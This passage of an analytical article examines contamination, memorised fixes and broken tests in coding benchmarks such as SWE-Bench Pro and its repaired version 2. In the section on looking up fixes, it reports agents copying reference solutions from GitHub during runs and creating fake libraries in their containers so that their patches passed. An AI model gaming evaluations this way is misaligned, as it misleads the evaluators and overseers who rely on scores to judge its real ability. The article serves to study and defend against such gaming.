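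Even a perfect measurement on one model wouldn't apply to another. A remembered fix adds to the score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. If a model can solve a share s of the tasks by skill, and remembers enough to solve a share r, with no connection between the two, exposure raises its score by

gain = r × (1 − s)

When r is 14%, memory adds 10.5 points to the score of a model that solves 25% of the tasks by skill, but only 2.8 points to the score of one that solves 80%. The same amount of memory raises a better model's score less, which could explain some of the decline that Wu and colleagues found, even if newer models remember just as much.

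In practice, which fixes a model remembers is probably related to which tasks it could solve anyway. The second model gains nothing if it remembers only fixes for tasks it could already solve, and gains the full 14 points if it remembers only fixes for tasks it couldn't. The latter case matters most for tasks like those in OpenAI's audit whose tests require a name that the issue never mentions.

The scaffold also affects how many points a model loses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 6 points in the disguised repositories, partly because it explored far more, taking 100 steps per task instead of 46. With a limit of 50 steps, it would probably have lost more, even though it had memorized the same amount.

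Correcting a particular model's score for benchmark exposure would require a second version of the model, trained on the same data except for the benchmark's fixes and tested in the same scaffold. Singh did this by fine-tuning small models, using artificial tasks. Doing it for pretraining would mean paying for the whole training run twice.

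## Benchmarks built to resist contamination

Because it is hard to correct a score for contamination, some benchmark makers try to prevent it instead. Some use tasks that are newer than the models' training data. Others use code that model developers have legal or practical reasons not to train on. Others have engineers write new tasks and keep most of them secret.

| Problem | Fresh public tasks | Copyleft or private code | Tasks written for the benchmark |
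|---|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the fix | Protects until training data catches up | Private code protects; copyleft code may not | Protects while the solution stays secret |
| The model knows the project | Little protection | Private code protects | Little protection if the project is public |
| The agent finds the fix online | No protection | Private code protects | Protects while the solution stays secret |
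| The tests reject good patches | No protection | No protection | Depends on the authors |

### Fresh tasks

*SWE-rebench* and a similar project, SWE-bench-Live, keep collecting recent GitHub issues. The SWE-rebench team also runs every model itself. When developers report their own SWE-bench results, they often use heavily tuned prompts, submit the best of several attempts, or use scaffolds they developed on SWE-bench tasks. Any of these can raise a score without improving the model.

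The protection is temporary. A fix from June is new to a model whose training data ends in May, but the next model may train on it. The benchmark therefore has to keep changing, and a score from spring isn't comparable with one from autumn unless someone reruns the older models. The sets of usable tasks are also small. With 294 tasks and a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points. If only 50 of those tasks are newer than a model's training data, the margin is about 14 points.

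Fresh tasks also don't stop an agent from looking up the answer. They are mined from merged pull requests, so the fix is already public when testing begins.

### Copyleft and private code

SWE-Bench Pro takes its public and held-out tasks from 23 projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. Anyone may use this code, but people who distribute a program built on it must share their own source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this condition to discourage companies from training on the code. For the commercial tasks, they bought 18 private codebases from startups.

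The licences seem to have done little to prevent contamination, since the code is still on the public web. Anthropic found signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a similar warning next to the model's Pro score.

Private code is less likely to have appeared in training data, and models do much worse on it. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Memorization of public code could explain part of this gap, but the two sets of tasks come from different codebases, and Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of company code.

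But private code is hard to get. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of only ten tasks, built from codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The highest score is 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Each system attempted each task eight times, which makes the score on those tasks more reliable, but ten tasks can't represent company programming in general. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the private code to the model's developer, who must then keep it out of training data.

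### Tasks written for the benchmark

Cursor takes the tasks in CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the company's comparison. The code changes are larger, with a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. In one task, a developer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent has to work out from the code and logs that a build tool is carrying an old error into later attempts.

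Cursor states that this design completely avoids contamination of the training set. That is plausible for other companies' models but less reassuring for Cursor's own Composer 2, because Cursor chose its base model partly by how well it predicted the company's internal code, and tracked CursorBench scores during RL. Neither step puts a benchmark task into the training data, but decisions based on the same code or tasks can still favour Composer. Cursor also keeps replacing the tasks with larger ones, so scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable.

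*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a less secret benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal, a network of freelancers. For each task, an engineer picks a recent version of a project they know, writes a change request and solves it without publishing the solution. Engineers may not use bugs already fixed in public. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Toptal has released 24 tasks and withheld 76. Since 98 of the 100 tasks concern public projects, a model's training data may include much of the project, but it shouldn't include the change.

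Each author also writes the grading program, which awards partial credit. If criterion i has weight w_i and the patch earns c_i on it (between 0 and 1), the score is normally

r = Σ w_i c_i

Some criteria are "blockers". If a patch fails one, its score can't exceed a cap, such as 0.6. A patch that fails only one criterion, worth 0.2, scores 0.8 if that criterion is an ordinary one and 0.6 if it is a blocker with that cap. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as a ban on editing the project's own tests, and a patch that violates one scores zero.

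The team checks each grading program before release. The program must give the task author's solution a score of 1 and the unchanged project a score of 0. For 35 tasks, it must also accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it must reject a patch that cheats. These checks are much more thorough than the usual check with the gold patch, but they take a lot of expert work. Thirty-nine engineers contributed tasks, and the final 100 tasks come from only 17 of them.

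Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit on average and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a significant difference. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 46.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and three other models between 32% and 34%. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't shares of tasks solved. The four lowest-scoring models earned full credit on fewer than 4% of their runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would succeed at ordinary work.

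Tasks written from scratch can also have incomplete descriptions. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for auditing coding benchmarks, notes that task authors routinely leave out requirements they expect any reader to infer.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro became the main public benchmark after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

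In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents explored each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

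The faults were of four main kinds:

- The tests demand details of the implementation that the instructions don't specify.
- The instructions omit required behaviour that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- The instructions are misleading or contradict the tests.

Tests that check too little raise scores, while the other faults lower them. The true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

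A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with this many faults. It means the best system solved 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often. Even if the system passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the fix or looked it up.

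OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models.

### Why 30% and 66% count different things

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then revised the benchmark. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 (66%). The table counts each task once, by the main fault the revision addressed.

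| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

OpenAI counted tasks it judged to be broken, while Dan and colleagues counted every task they removed and every task for which they changed at least one of its own files. For 223 tasks, they changed only the grading files. In four Go projects, for example, the grading program had been testing the whole repository and sometimes ran out of memory or time, so the new version tests only the relevant part. This makes grading more reliable, but it doesn't mean that every earlier result on those tasks was wrong.

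Without these 223 tasks, the total falls to 257, or 35%, close to the OpenAI engineers' 34%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different definitions, but it shows that the 66% doesn't mean OpenAI missed half of the broken tasks.

Repaired instructions had to state every behaviour that the gold patch adds and the hidden tests check, without explaining how to implement it. Engineers never changed a test to match the instructions, and they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

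One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires `Sample`, but the original instructions led agents to return `Sample.app`. No system solved the task in the team's earlier runs. After the team added a line about removing `.app`, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

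A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the gold patch, then had to solve each repaired task from the new text. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In total, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of audits had flagged.

### Looking up fixes during the test

Even when a benchmark task isn't faulty, an agent may find the published fix on GitHub or in the project's later commits during the run, as it may in training.

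Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The other 114 tasks weren't necessarily beyond the model's ability. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a copy of the official fix will pass, but a good patch that the model writes itself may fail. Agents can also pass a task on one run and fail it on another. But chance alone should produce changes in both directions, and the changes were very lopsided in another repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Dan and colleagues report that blocking access there turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 failures into successes.

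How often agents look up answers varies widely. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. A score obtained with the network open is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked the trajectories.

Version 2 has three countermeasures:

1. While the agent works, its container can connect only to the model. The team also turns off web tools that run outside the container.
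2. The project's history contains no later commits, so the agent can't find the fix there.
3. The grading program applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there.

The fresh container matters because an agent can change things that aren't part of its patch. When some agents couldn't download a library, they made a fake version of it in their own container. Their patches passed the tests there but failed in the fresh container. A patch that included the fake library could still pass, so the team also inspects the patches.

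These measures make the test less like ordinary programming, where developers routinely look things up. They also can't stop a model from using a fix it memorized in training, and all the public fixes in version 2 are older than the models the team tested.

### Scores on version 2

Version 2 has 642 tasks, 51 of which form a separate hard set. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Scaffold | All tasks | Hard tasks |
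|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. Some of the remaining failures on the original benchmark came from flaws in the tasks. In a sample of 27 tasks, every system failed the same 18 before the instructions were repaired. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

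Dan and colleagues argue that every task must be solvable because at least one system solved it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model could pass a badly described task by remembering the fix. The second engineers' solutions are better evidence, but they cover only tasks with edited instructions.

The hard set separates the systems more clearly, but it has only 51 tasks, so each one is worth about two percentage points. Gemini's score of 58.8% has an uncertainty range of about 45% to 71%. The team chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, then edited the instructions for 39 of them. Some tasks may therefore have qualified because of faults that the team later fixed.

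Rankings also differ between benchmarks. On version 2, Fable 5.1 scored two points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE it scored 17 points lower. Memorized fixes could contribute to this, but the benchmarks also differ in scaffolds, grading and type of work. At scores above 95%, version 2 is more useful for confirming that a system works reliably than for ranking the best systems.

### Requirements that only the tests contain

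When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, a model that has seen the fix has an advantage, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured this problem in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded development milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the description didn't give and an agent couldn't infer.

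Ding compared parts of the code that had such a hidden requirement with similar parts that didn't. The parts with one failed in 80.6% of runs, and the others in 48.4%. Ding also withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled, so an agent could get everything else right and still fail.

Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but left the overall ranking of systems much the same. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the names the original developers chose. Ding also checked four other benchmarks. At least a third of the tasks had hidden requirements when the descriptions came from release notes or a model's summaries, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

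However, screening doesn't always work so well. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models to judge whether every reasonable fix would pass a task's tests. The method flagged 89% of tasks with known problems and 4% of sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had already screened for tests that reject reasonable fixes, and 35% (258) of SWE-Bench Pro's original public tasks. OpenAI's engineers counted fewer Pro tasks as broken, even though they included every kind of fault, but the models applied a stricter standard and rated 143 of the 258 as only mildly affected.

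Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise the scores of the top 30 systems by up to 12 points. Some of those patches are probably wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

Adding the missing details to the instructions is safer than loosening the tests, but it can give away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes revealing only the names that link the new code to the tests, where each is located, and how to call it. For a task about language settings in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, this takes a few lines. A fuller hint in the style of SWE-Bench Pro is 13 times as long and also explains which command to run and which error to raise.

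In the paper's tests, such explanations helped agents solve more tasks, but they also revealed parts of the solution. Revealing more names brought little benefit. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 131 Pro tasks with all the hints in the same short format. It solved 91 when the hints revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, and between 92 and 95 when they revealed 4.8 to 17.2. Each version ran only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

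### What a score report should disclose

A benchmark score is much easier to interpret if the report includes the following:

- **The scaffold and its limits.** Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Inkling's by 7.5. It also affected cost, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.
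- **The number of attempts.** The report should state how many times the agent tried each task and how the developers chose the patch to submit.
- **Network access and project history.** *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, names its scaffold for SWE-Bench Pro and explains that the team changed the official container so that agents couldn't find fixes in the Git logs.
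- **Overlap with the training data.** This should cover which projects the developers excluded, how they searched for copies, and whether they used the benchmark to choose checkpoints or settings.
- **The score on a cleaned subset.** Developers should give this next to the full score and list the tasks they removed, so that others can recalculate their own scores on the same tasks.

Ganhotra proposes a similar rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include manual review results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and the remaining uncertainty. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about Verified and Pro without labels for individual tasks.

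Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. The same objection applies to CursorBench, although Cursor has published examples and statistics. A private benchmark may have as many faulty tests as SWE-Bench Pro did, and its owner can choose tasks that suit its own model.

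Publishing every task would remove the protection against contamination. ExpertCrowd-SWE's partial release is a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can examine the 24 public tasks and their grading programs. They still have to trust that the 76 hidden tasks are of similar quality. An independent auditor could inspect the hidden tasks and publish the number and type of faults without revealing the tasks themselves.
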